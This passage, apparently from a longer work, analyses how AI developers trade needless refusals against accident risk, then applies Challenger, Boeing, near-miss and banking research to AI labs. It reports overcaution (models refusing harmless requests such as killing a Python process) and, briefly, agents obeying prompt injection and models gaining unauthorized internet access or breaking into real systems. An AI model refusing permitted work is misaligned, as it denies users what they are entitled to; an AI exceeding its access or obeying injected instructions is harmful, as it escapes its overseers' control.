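The left side is the expected saving on accidents, as in the earlier test for safety measures. On the right, r₀ and r₁ are the percentages of harmless requests that the model refuses before and after the change, and v is what each percentage point costs the developer in lost business.

The figures in the table are invented. An accident costs the developer $1 billion, and each percentage point of needless refusals costs it $20 million a year. Losses are in millions of dollars a year.

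| Filter | Harmless requests refused | Yearly chance of a serious accident | Loss from refusals | Expected loss from accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.5% | 10% | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Medium | 2% | 5% | 40 | 50 | **90** |
| Strict | 5% | 3% | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Very strict | 12% | 2% | 240 | 20 | 260 |

In this example, the medium filter is the cheapest for the developer. If an accident costs the developer only $500 million, or if users lose patience and each percentage point of refusals costs $50 million, the loose filter becomes cheapest. But if an accident costs society $5 billion, and refusals cost society the same as they cost the developer, the strict filter is best overall. Users may therefore complain that the medium filter is too strict even though it is too loose for society.

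Developers also see the losses caused by too much caution much more clearly than the losses caution prevents. With ten million harmless requests a day, the medium filter wrongly refuses 200,000. Users post the silliest examples online, and the company can count the cancellations. It can also count the suspicious requests the filter blocked, but nobody can tell which of those would have led to harm.

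A developer that switches from the medium filter to the loose one immediately saves $30 million a year on refusals but adds $50 million a year to its expected accident losses. It still has a 59% chance of getting through the next five years without an accident, and until one happens its accounts show only the savings.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

Developers have faced complaints about excessive caution since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version of it. The company feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of making its work hard to check. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. Two graduate students had already published their own copy by then.

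OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. One would expect that if the delay had worked, but critics could also take it as proof that the delay had been pointless. No known disaster followed the full release either, so the critics were probably right about GPT-2. People still bring up GPT-2 when a developer describes a new model as too dangerous to release.

By 2023 the complaints were mostly about refusals. *XSTest* (2023), a set of test questions by Paul Röttger and colleagues, documented the problem in several models, including Meta's Llama 2. One configuration of Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, calling the question "not meaningful", while another answered it. Programmers made fun of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for refusing to explain how to "kill" a Python process, the usual term for stopping a running program. When Anthropic launched Claude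 3 in March 2024, it admitted that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily and advertised fewer refusals as an improvement.

Google's trouble with Gemini in February 2024 came instead from overcorrecting for stereotypes. Image generators had tended to produce them, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but it did not allow for requests where this made no sense. Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and did not restore the feature until August, and then only for some paying users. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% on the Monday after the suspension, though a single day's fall is only a rough guide to what the affair cost.

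### OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive chats

In September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, ChatGPT users noticed that the company was sending emotionally sensitive messages to a more careful model than the one they had chosen. Many paying customers complained that OpenAI was treating them like children and had not told them about the switch.

In October Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said that OpenAI now had better tools and could safely relax most of the restrictions. He also promised erotica for verified adults from December, but the company later postponed it.

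OpenAI estimated that month that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was more than a million people, but users for whom the restrictions were mostly a nuisance outnumbered them by more than 600 to one. The users whom the careful model may have helped were also unlikely to post about it. Within the same few weeks, OpenAI faced lawsuits for too little caution and complaints about too much. It is unclear how many people the restrictions protected.

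### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards were stricter than ideal. It sent cybersecurity requests, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said these switches, which it called fallbacks, happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. At a rate of 5%, someone who started ten sessions a day would see one every other day on average.

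Specialists ran into the filters far more often. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, in a test by Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator. Vals AI, another evaluator, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Strict filters can therefore lower the published scores that customers use to compare models.

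Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company accepted so many mistakes. It argues that Fable 5 could have given real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology questions and released the model at once. In the race models, a developer in a hurry cuts safety, but here haste caused some of the excess caution, because Anthropic chose a crude safeguard rather than wait for a more precise one.

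Users also objected to a limit they could not see. Anthropic made Fable 5 give weaker help with building advanced language models because it feared speeding up developers with poorer safeguards. The company mentioned the limit in its technical report, but the product did not tell users when it applied. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called this the damaging part of the launch's safety story.

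Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologized, decided to make the limit visible, and warned that users might see more mistaken refusals as it refined its filters. A limit on helping others build AI also protects Anthropic from competition, so it is hard for outsiders to accept the limit purely as a safety measure.

Days after these complaints, the US government penalized Anthropic for too little caution. The order that led the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12 came after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's fix was a new filter that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time but also catches more harmless coding requests. The threat of losing permission to sell the model mattered more to the company than annoying programmers.

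Part of that penalty is measurable. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because its cybersecurity filters interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking.

### Measuring needless refusals

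Researchers measure over-refusal by asking a model questions that sound dangerous but are not. *XSTest*, by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones. Without the unsafe questions, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. They concluded that models often react to particular words rather than to what the user is asking.

*OR-Bench* (2024), by Justin Cui and colleagues, generates its questions automatically, so it has far more of them, about 80,000. It counts a refusal as an over-refusal if the model could have given a safe and plausible answer. In one borderline example from OpenAI, a shopkeeper asks which common shoplifting methods to look out for.

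Some developers publish similar figures for their own models. Anthropic's September 2026 report on Fable 5.1 gives results for two sets of requests, one clearly harmful and the other sensitive but harmless, across 16 subject areas and seven languages. The table shows the results for the model alone and for the Claude.ai app, where Anthropic adds standing instructions called a system prompt.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, model alone | Harmful requests handled safely, Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai |
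|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

For Fable 5.1, the instructions prevent about 49 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests and cause about three needless refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. But harmless requests are much more common. If users sent 1,000 sensitive but harmless requests for every harmful one (an invented ratio), the instructions would cause about 70 needless refusals for each harmful answer they prevented.

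These refusal rates leave out much of what users complained about, because Anthropic measured them without the separate filters it adds to its products. By itself, Fable 5 refused almost none of the harmless requests, but at launch the filters sent most biology questions to another model. A developer could therefore report almost no over-refusal while many of its customers encountered it every day.

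### Reducing both kinds of error

A model that refuses often can still be unsafe. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models that anyone can download. They found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it gave harmful answers to dangerous ones (r = −0.03). On OR-Bench, the Indian model Airavata refused 41% of harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to 12% of the dangerous ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, both figures were below 1%. DeepSeek-R1-7B also refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests, but gave harmful answers to 30% of the dangerous ones.

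Caution still has drawbacks. The correlation compares models of very different quality, and once a developer has made its filter as accurate as it can, it still has to choose between refusing more harmless requests and answering more harmful ones. Anthropic found, for example, that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity-related coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more harmless ones. A developer with Airavata's results, however, could reduce both errors. The figures for harmful answers are also less certain than those for refusals, because the two AI models that graded the responses disagreed more often about harmful answers.

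Some refusals protect nobody. Llama-3-8B refused to respond when a user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. A later version, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Users who complain about these refusals are pointing out errors that a developer can fix without giving up any safety.

Greater accuracy can even make a stricter filter worthwhile. Suppose the developer in the invented example improves its filter so that, at every setting, it refuses 85% fewer harmless requests and stops just as many attackers. The total loss falls from $90 million to $56 million with the medium filter and from $130 million to $45 million with the strict one. The strict filter now produces the smallest loss, so the developer has a financial reason to be more careful.

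Anthropic reported that its August update reduced biology-related fallbacks in Fable 5 by 85%. It retrained the filter with more detailed rules about harmless uses, but it also began allowing questions it had blocked as a precaution. Anthropic said the new filter still generally caught dangerous requests but didn't give a rate, so it isn't clear whether the update reduced safety.

Developers can also use information outside the request itself, such as who is asking. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to everyone, with strong safeguards, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A verified hospital laboratory then has less reason to complain about filters meant for unverified users, although small organizations may find it harder to get approval.

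More accurate filters will satisfy critics who object to a safeguard's mistakes. The programmers who laughed at Claude 2.1, for example, were not asking it to help attackers. Even Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* considered Anthropic's caution understandable, given Fable 5's hacking ability. But better filters won't satisfy critics who object to a safeguard's purpose, some of whom hold political power.

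### "Woke AI" and accusations of fear-mongering

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. One of its examples of a model that fails this standard is one that changed the race or sex of historical figures, much as Gemini had. A developer that loses a contract for breaking these rules may have to pay for removing the model.

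The order applies only to what the government buys, and it does not discourage testing for dangerous abilities. Its examples include real errors, which a developer would want to fix anyway. But officials and developers may disagree about what counts as neutral. A developer could drop a filter against abuse of minority groups for fear that an official will call it ideological, even if the order does not require dropping it.

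In October 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it used fear to bend regulation to its own advantage. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, but that law gives it little protection from start-ups. Rules that cost every company about the same weigh most heavily on small ones, but SB 53 reserves its most demanding duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

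Altman's remark about Anthropic's "fear-based marketing" was a similar charge. A developer can avoid such accusations by keeping quiet about the dangers it finds.

### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on how Claude could be used, so a more accurate filter would not have settled the dispute. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

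Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the court's account of what followed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, directed it to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused two days later. Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a supply chain risk on March 3. On March 6 the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The ban also prevents other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

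Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one of the designations was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

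*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the court's majority thought the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing functions that the Pentagon considered necessary and authorized by contract.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

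The majority's reasoning could affect any developer that keeps control over its model after selling it. The developer can use that control to stop misuse, but could also use it to withhold something the customer depends on. A military buyer has reason to worry about this whatever its view of autonomous weapons. A developer that wants government contracts therefore has a reason to give up some control.

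Anthropic could afford the penalty. The $200 million contract equals about 0.01% of the company's value when it listed its shares, and the dispute also brought it users who had left ChatGPT. A small developer that sold mainly to the military might not survive such a ban.

Within four months, the US government penalized Anthropic both for restricting Claude too much and for restricting Fable 5 too little. The penalties concerned different uses, so a developer interested only in profit could have avoided both by dropping its limits for the Pentagon and tightening its filters for everyone else. Such a developer would choose safeguards to satisfy the current government, whether or not they made a serious accident less likely.

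## How organizations come to treat warning signs as normal

A developer that loosens a safeguard will usually see nothing go wrong at first. If it loosens a filter and a few years pass without an incident, its staff could easily conclude that they had never needed the stricter one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. An organization breaches one of its safety standards, nothing bad follows, and people gradually come to see the breach as normal. Vaughan developed the idea while studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

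### The O-rings on Challenger

Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had expected no damage to the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, the gas eroded one. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, estimated how much erosion a ring could survive. The damaged ring had lost less than that, so they cleared the next flight.

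Vaughan found that each time the damage came back, engineers formally recorded it as a possible danger, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. Each review started from what the previous one had accepted, so NASA came to tolerate more and more erosion without ever deciding to lower its standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, criticized the engineers for treating the undamaged part of a ring as a safety margin when, he wrote, "erosion was a clue that something was wrong."

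In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the damage did not alarm the people who saw it. After a flight with erosion, the next often had less or none, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. When something unusual happened, its causes seemed too unusual to recur. Later the damage became so frequent that it seemed normal for the booster. The shuttle also had faults in many parts on every mission, so the O-rings did not stand out. NASA stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it would not delay the schedule to study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

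The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. It was 36°F at liftoff. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

The engineers lacked the data to persuade the managers, partly because the discussion centred on flights with damaged rings, and those had taken place in both cold and warm weather. When the commission added the flights without damage, the link to cold was obvious. The rings were damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

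### Why a larger penalty may not help

Vaughan began the research expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules. Instead, the records showed that people had followed NASA's procedures and believed the shuttle was safe to fly. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's conclusion that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'".

If a developer has come to treat warning signs as normal, the prospect of losses may not make it careful, because it has to recognize a risk before it can weigh what it could lose. Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that punishment is a poor deterrent once an organization has come to see its own deviance as acceptable.

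In the earlier example, an accident would cost the developer $1 billion. Spending $50 million on tests is worthwhile because they lower the chance of an accident from 10% to 4%, an expected saving of $60 million. Suppose that after several safe releases the staff sincerely believe the chance is only 1% and that the tests would lower it to 0.4%. They would then expect the tests to save only $6 million. An accident would have to cost more than $8.3 billion before the tests seemed worthwhile to them. If they thought an accident was impossible, no penalty would be large enough to justify the tests.

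It is unclear how many companies this describes. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found signs that costs and benefits had been carefully weighed in only two. But Vaughan also mentions electrical equipment executives who fixed prices knowing it was illegal. A heavier penalty might have stopped them.

NASA's later history shows that even a disaster may not make an organization cautious for long. The agency grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years after Challenger, set up a system to track faults and brought astronauts into launch decisions. It then completed 87 flights safely. On the next one, in February 2003, Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth because foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights too. Four months before, a piece had damaged a booster on the shuttle Atlantis, and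 NASA had kept flying.

Vaughan, who worked on the Columbia investigation, found nearly the same causes as in the Challenger accident. Budget cuts had again reduced the safety staff, and the safety offices still got their money from the activities they were supposed to check. Safe flights had made the cuts easier to justify. Vaughan adds that any accidents the reforms after Challenger prevented can't be seen in hindsight, so the reforms may have achieved more than Columbia suggests.

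A penalty could still work indirectly if fear of it led a company to pay independent reviewers to check its estimates. At NASA, independent checking weakened while everything seemed to be going well.

### Near misses that look like successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how people judge a manager who escapes failure by luck. Students and people who worked for NASA or its contractors each read about a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager was short of time, skipped a review and did not investigate a possible design flaw.

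The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, and only the outcome changed. In one, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the sun happened to be in a position that let the spacecraft keep sending data. In the last, the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

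An AI company that judged its managers this way would reward a manager whose rushed release avoided an accident by chance. Other managers would then have a reason to rush too, even if the company wanted safe products.

In *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen describe another experiment, which tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive when a severe storm was likely. They all knew that a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, but half also heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About 75% of this group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

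Both groups said they believed the 40% figure. If the drivers had suspected it was too high, the earlier storms would have been a sensible reason to take the risk. Instead, the near misses had apparently made people more comfortable with the same risk. At those odds, a rover would get through three storms in a row 22% of the time, so a short run of luck is not unusual. The participants might have been more careful with a real rover.

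### When a near miss makes people more careful

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and fewer if they saw it as one that almost happened. They studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling.

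In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" from "vulnerable" near misses. When a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents may decide that the city can cope with hurricanes, and they then see the near miss as resilient. If they hear how much damage the storm would have done at full strength, they see it as vulnerable and are more likely to prepare for the next one. Dillon thinks a near miss changes how bad people expect a disaster to be more than how likely they think it is.

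Personality also affects how people interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal*, a study of 298 people, found that some tend to see near misses as signs of vulnerability and others as signs of resilience. A ten-item questionnaire measuring this tendency helped predict their responses to an imagined disaster.

AI developers can describe a near miss as a harmless mistake or as a warning. When a reversed sign caused GPT-2 to learn overnight to write offensive text, OpenAI could have told its staff that the mistake did no harm and that someone noticed it in the morning. It could also have told them that a training run had optimized the model for the wrong goal for hours while nobody was watching. Both accounts would have been true, but the research suggests that only the second would have made people more careful.

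Dillon cites a study of two 1996 hurricanes that offers some reassurance to any developers who worry that too many warnings will lead people to ignore them. People in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the needless evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to evacuate.

### Do AI laboratories drift in the same way?

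Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI laboratories are also prone to treating warning signs as normal. They draw on Challenger, Three Mile Island and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes to describe four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.

Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. At NASA it reversed the burden of proof, so that people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe. AI developers face strong pressure to release quickly, and the Raine family alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned testing to a week. Barkett and colleagues say the burden of proof has shifted in AI too, but they rely largely on general work on races between developers, including Armstrong and colleagues' model. Records of release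 decisions would be better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their training in 2026, so safety concerns can still delay work.

Developers gain false assurance from past success when they treat the absence of a disaster as proof of safety. If a model passes its tests and causes no visible trouble, people trust both the model and the tests more. But the next model can do more, so the old record may not apply to it, just as earlier shuttle launches revealed little about how O-rings would perform at 36°F.

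The break-in at Hugging Face may be the closest AI example, because one of OpenAI's teams had seen unauthorized internet access in the test environment two months earlier. It would be a case of normalization if people had reviewed that warning and decided the risk was acceptable, but not if the warning never reached the right people or they were still working on it.

Structural secrecy occurs when an organization's structure keeps people from seeing how serious a problem is, even if nobody is trying to conceal it. NASA's leaders knew about the O-ring damage but relied on the project engineers to explain what it meant. Barkett and colleagues suggest that warnings from safety teams at AI companies may likewise fail to reach or influence the people who decide on releases. They point to researchers who left and complained publicly that their employers put products before safety. These complaints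 are at best indirect evidence of structural secrecy, since leaders may have understood the warnings and disagreed with them.

### Boeing and the loss of independent oversight

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company does much of its regulator's work. When Airbus announced a more efficient rival, Boeing updated its old 737 rather than design a new aircraft. Updating it was faster and cheaper, and spared airlines expensive simulator training for their pilots. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down.

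MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing later gave it more power and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing also used past success to persuade regulators. It argued that the system had worked well in a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways.

Boeing employees carried out much of the safety analysis on behalf of the FAA, the US aviation regulator. According to Barkett and colleagues, a congressional investigation found that FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to force down a Lion Air flight, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency still let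 the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed for the same reason, killing 157 people.

Boeing's case involved deception as well as a gradual acceptance of warning signs. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the one who was tried. Penalties for deception might therefore have helped at Boeing, even if they would have done little at NASA.

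AI developers also largely check themselves. They write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether the results should stop a release. Barkett and colleagues warn that as expertise concentrates inside the labs, outsiders will find it harder to judge the most advanced systems.

AI has never had a regulator with the FAA's powers, so there was little oversight to weaken. Oversight has recently grown somewhat stronger through new reporting laws and outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute. The Boeing comparison is more useful as a warning about how a future regulator could come to depend on the companies it oversees.

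Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence fits normalization but does not prove it. A laboratory that loosens its safety policy, for example, may have learned that a rule was unnecessary. They suggest that future research check whether laboratories change their policies after new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or loosen them when competition increases, which would suggest drift.

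### AI agents that have been lucky so far

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that companies know AI models are unreliable but increasingly let AI agents take consequential actions. Agents are systems that can do things such as send emails or run code. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads them may obey the attacker instead of its user. Rehberger argued that because nothing goes wrong most of the time, companies relax their precautions or stop asking a person to approve each action.

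In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) shared Rehberger's concern and asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm and made headlines. Customers and courts have little to react to until that happens.

A safe record may be even less reassuring for AI agents than it was for the space shuttle. The cold weather that contributed to the Challenger accident came by chance, but attackers deliberately look for weak systems, and they have more reason to attack agents as people trust them with more money and data. An agent that has handled a million emails safely may not have encountered a capable attacker.

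The companies in Rehberger's examples may also be acting more deliberately than Vaughan's theory assumes. A company that warns its customers about prompt injection knows about the danger, and may release the agent anyway because the customer would bear most of the loss. In that case the problem is that the company's own loss is smaller than the total loss to society, and making the company pay for successful attacks would give it a reason to be more careful.

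### How often does drift end in disaster?

The main objection to these comparisons is that the researchers chose cases that had ended in disaster. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 projects tolerate some recurring fault, and that ten of the 1,000 suffer a disaster for unrelated reasons. About nine of those ten will have tolerated a fault. Someone who studied only the disasters would find drift in nearly all of them, even though it caused none. The people discussing Challenger's launch beforehand made a similar mistake when they left out the flights without damage.

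Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster. They cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in all five industries it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. This suggests that drift is common, in which case most of it probably doesn't end in catastrophe. The space shuttle flew with many known faults on every mission, and two of those faults each destroyed a shuttle.

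*Failing to Learn?* (2010), by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, found that organizations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that the lessons of failure lasted longer. This is compatible with the near-miss experiments, because a failed launch is hard to mistake for a success.

Near misses are easier to overlook, but leaders can influence whether people notice them. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a later study, co-written by Madsen, of how NASA recognized its own near misses. People recognized more of them when leaders stressed the project's importance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency.

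AI developers have sometimes acted on warnings before an accident forced them to. Anthropic, for example, froze changes to its training environments in April 2026. But its models began breaking into real systems that same month, and the company did not notice until July.

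## Why rare disasters are underestimated after a quiet period

An organization can also become careless without ignoring any warning, because people tend to underestimate the risk of a rare disaster as the time since the last one grows. Economists call this disaster myopia. Guttentag and Herring (1986) used the idea in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* to explain why banks had lent so much money to countries that could not repay.

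Researchers have traced this mistake to two habits of mind. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and old disasters are hard to recall. People also stop paying attention to a risk once it seems small enough, and then treat it as zero. The perceived chance of a disaster therefore falls with each quiet year and eventually reaches zero, even if the true chance has stayed the same or risen.

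### Lending to countries that had always paid

Foreign bonds sold in the United States in the 1920s show how abruptly a good record can end. No major default occurred between 1920 and 1930, but by 1937, 84% of the bonds issued in those years were at least partly in default.

Four decades later, most of the bankers who remembered those defaults had left the business. Lending abroad looked safer than lending at home. From 1971 to 1980, Citibank's losses averaged 0.29% of its foreign loans and 0.70% of its domestic ones. Then a debt crisis broke out in August 1982. Eight of the ten largest American banks disclosed that they had lent more than their equity to five countries in difficulty, including Mexico and Brazil. Three of the eight had lent more than twice their equity.

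Interest rates give some idea of what bankers believed, because lenders charge more when they fear a default. Guttentag and Herring cite a study by Edwards, who used the rates on loans to five Latin American countries to estimate how likely lenders thought a default was. Between 1976 and 1980 the estimate rose significantly only for Venezuela, and it fell for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, even though debts were growing.

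Guttentag and Herring had warned in 1980 that the danger was increasing, so they were not relying only on hindsight. But they accept that nobody can prove a bank was myopic, even after a crisis, because nobody knows the true probability. A bank that lost heavily may have misjudged the risk or just been unlucky.

### How competition rewards those who ignore the risk

Competition can remove careful lenders before it removes those who misjudge risk. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a shock that destroys half the value of a loan (the figures are invented). A lender that takes the shock seriously has to charge an extra percentage point of interest a year to cover it, so borrowers prefer a lender that ignores the shock and charges less. The careless lender has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a shock, and a 67% chance of getting through twenty. The careful lender may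 lose most of its customers long before a shock occurs.

New lenders added to this pressure. Between 1973 and 1980, an average of 66 institutions a year entered the market for international loans. In a survey of banks, 70% said aggressive pricing by lenders trying to enter new markets was a very important reason for shrinking margins. A banker who saw the danger still had to match those prices or lose the business.

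Something similar happened inside the banks. Loan officers' pay and influence depended on current revenue, and many could expect to change jobs before their loans went bad. As lending grew more profitable, loan officers gained power over the staff who were supposed to limit the risk.

AI developers compete on speed more than on price, but the effect could be the same. A developer that delays its releases to guard against a disaster with a 1% yearly chance will fall behind a rival that does not. The rival has a 90% chance of going ten years without the disaster, and by then investors and customers may have decided that the careful developer was wasting time. In Han and colleagues' race model, a setback can deter carelessness only if it is likely to happen before the race ends, so a disaster this rare probably would not deter it.

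### The calm decade before 2008

Haldane (2009), then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, applied disaster myopia to the financial crisis in *Why banks failed the stress test*. Between October 1998 and June 2007, banks' share prices rose by almost 60% and their balance sheets more than tripled. Banks had much better computer models of risk than before, but they fed them mostly data from these unusually calm years. British economic growth had varied four times as much over the long run as in this period, and unemployment five times as much.

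Haldane calculated that a firm selling insurance in mid-2007 against falls in British share prices would have charged about 45% too little to cover any fall from the current level if it had based its prices on the calm years. Those years were even less informative about rarer and more severe losses, so the firm would have charged nearly 90% too little for insurance that paid out only after prices had halved.

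Weak incentives were a cause alongside disaster myopia. Before the crisis, British officials asked a group of banks why they tested themselves only against mild shocks. One banker replied that nobody had any incentive to run severe tests, because in a severe shock the staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the government would have to rescue the bank. Someone who reasons this way may estimate the risk correctly and still ignore it, much like the firms in Shavell's work that cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Unlike a banker who doesn't see the risk, such a person would respond to a larger penalty.

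Regulators can make the same mistake as the companies they supervise. Haldane admits that the authorities' stress tests relied too heavily on the calm years. Guttentag and Herring found that American bank supervisors did not systematically confront banks about their loans to individual countries until those loans had become very large.

### How little a clean record proves

A rational observer would also worry less as quiet years passed, because a clean record is some evidence of safety, though weak evidence when the risk is small.

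If each trial of a system has a 1 in 200 chance of ending in disaster, the chance of 100 trials without one is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. A record with no disasters is therefore the most likely result, even though a disaster is almost certain within 1,000 trials.

Statisticians can also work backwards from a clean record to the largest risk that is reasonably compatible with it. If the risk per trial is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

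p = 3/n,

which is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. It works for more than about 30 trials.

| Clean trials | Chance of such a record if the true risk is 1 in 200 | Upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|
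| 50 | 78% | 6% |
| 100 | 61% | 3% |
| 300 | 22% | 1% |
| 600 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.3% |

After 100 clean trials, the risk could still be as high as 3%, six times the true risk in the example. It takes about 600 clean trials to show with 95% confidence that the risk is no more than 1 in 200. If each trial were the release of a major AI model, a developer that released one a month would need 50 years.

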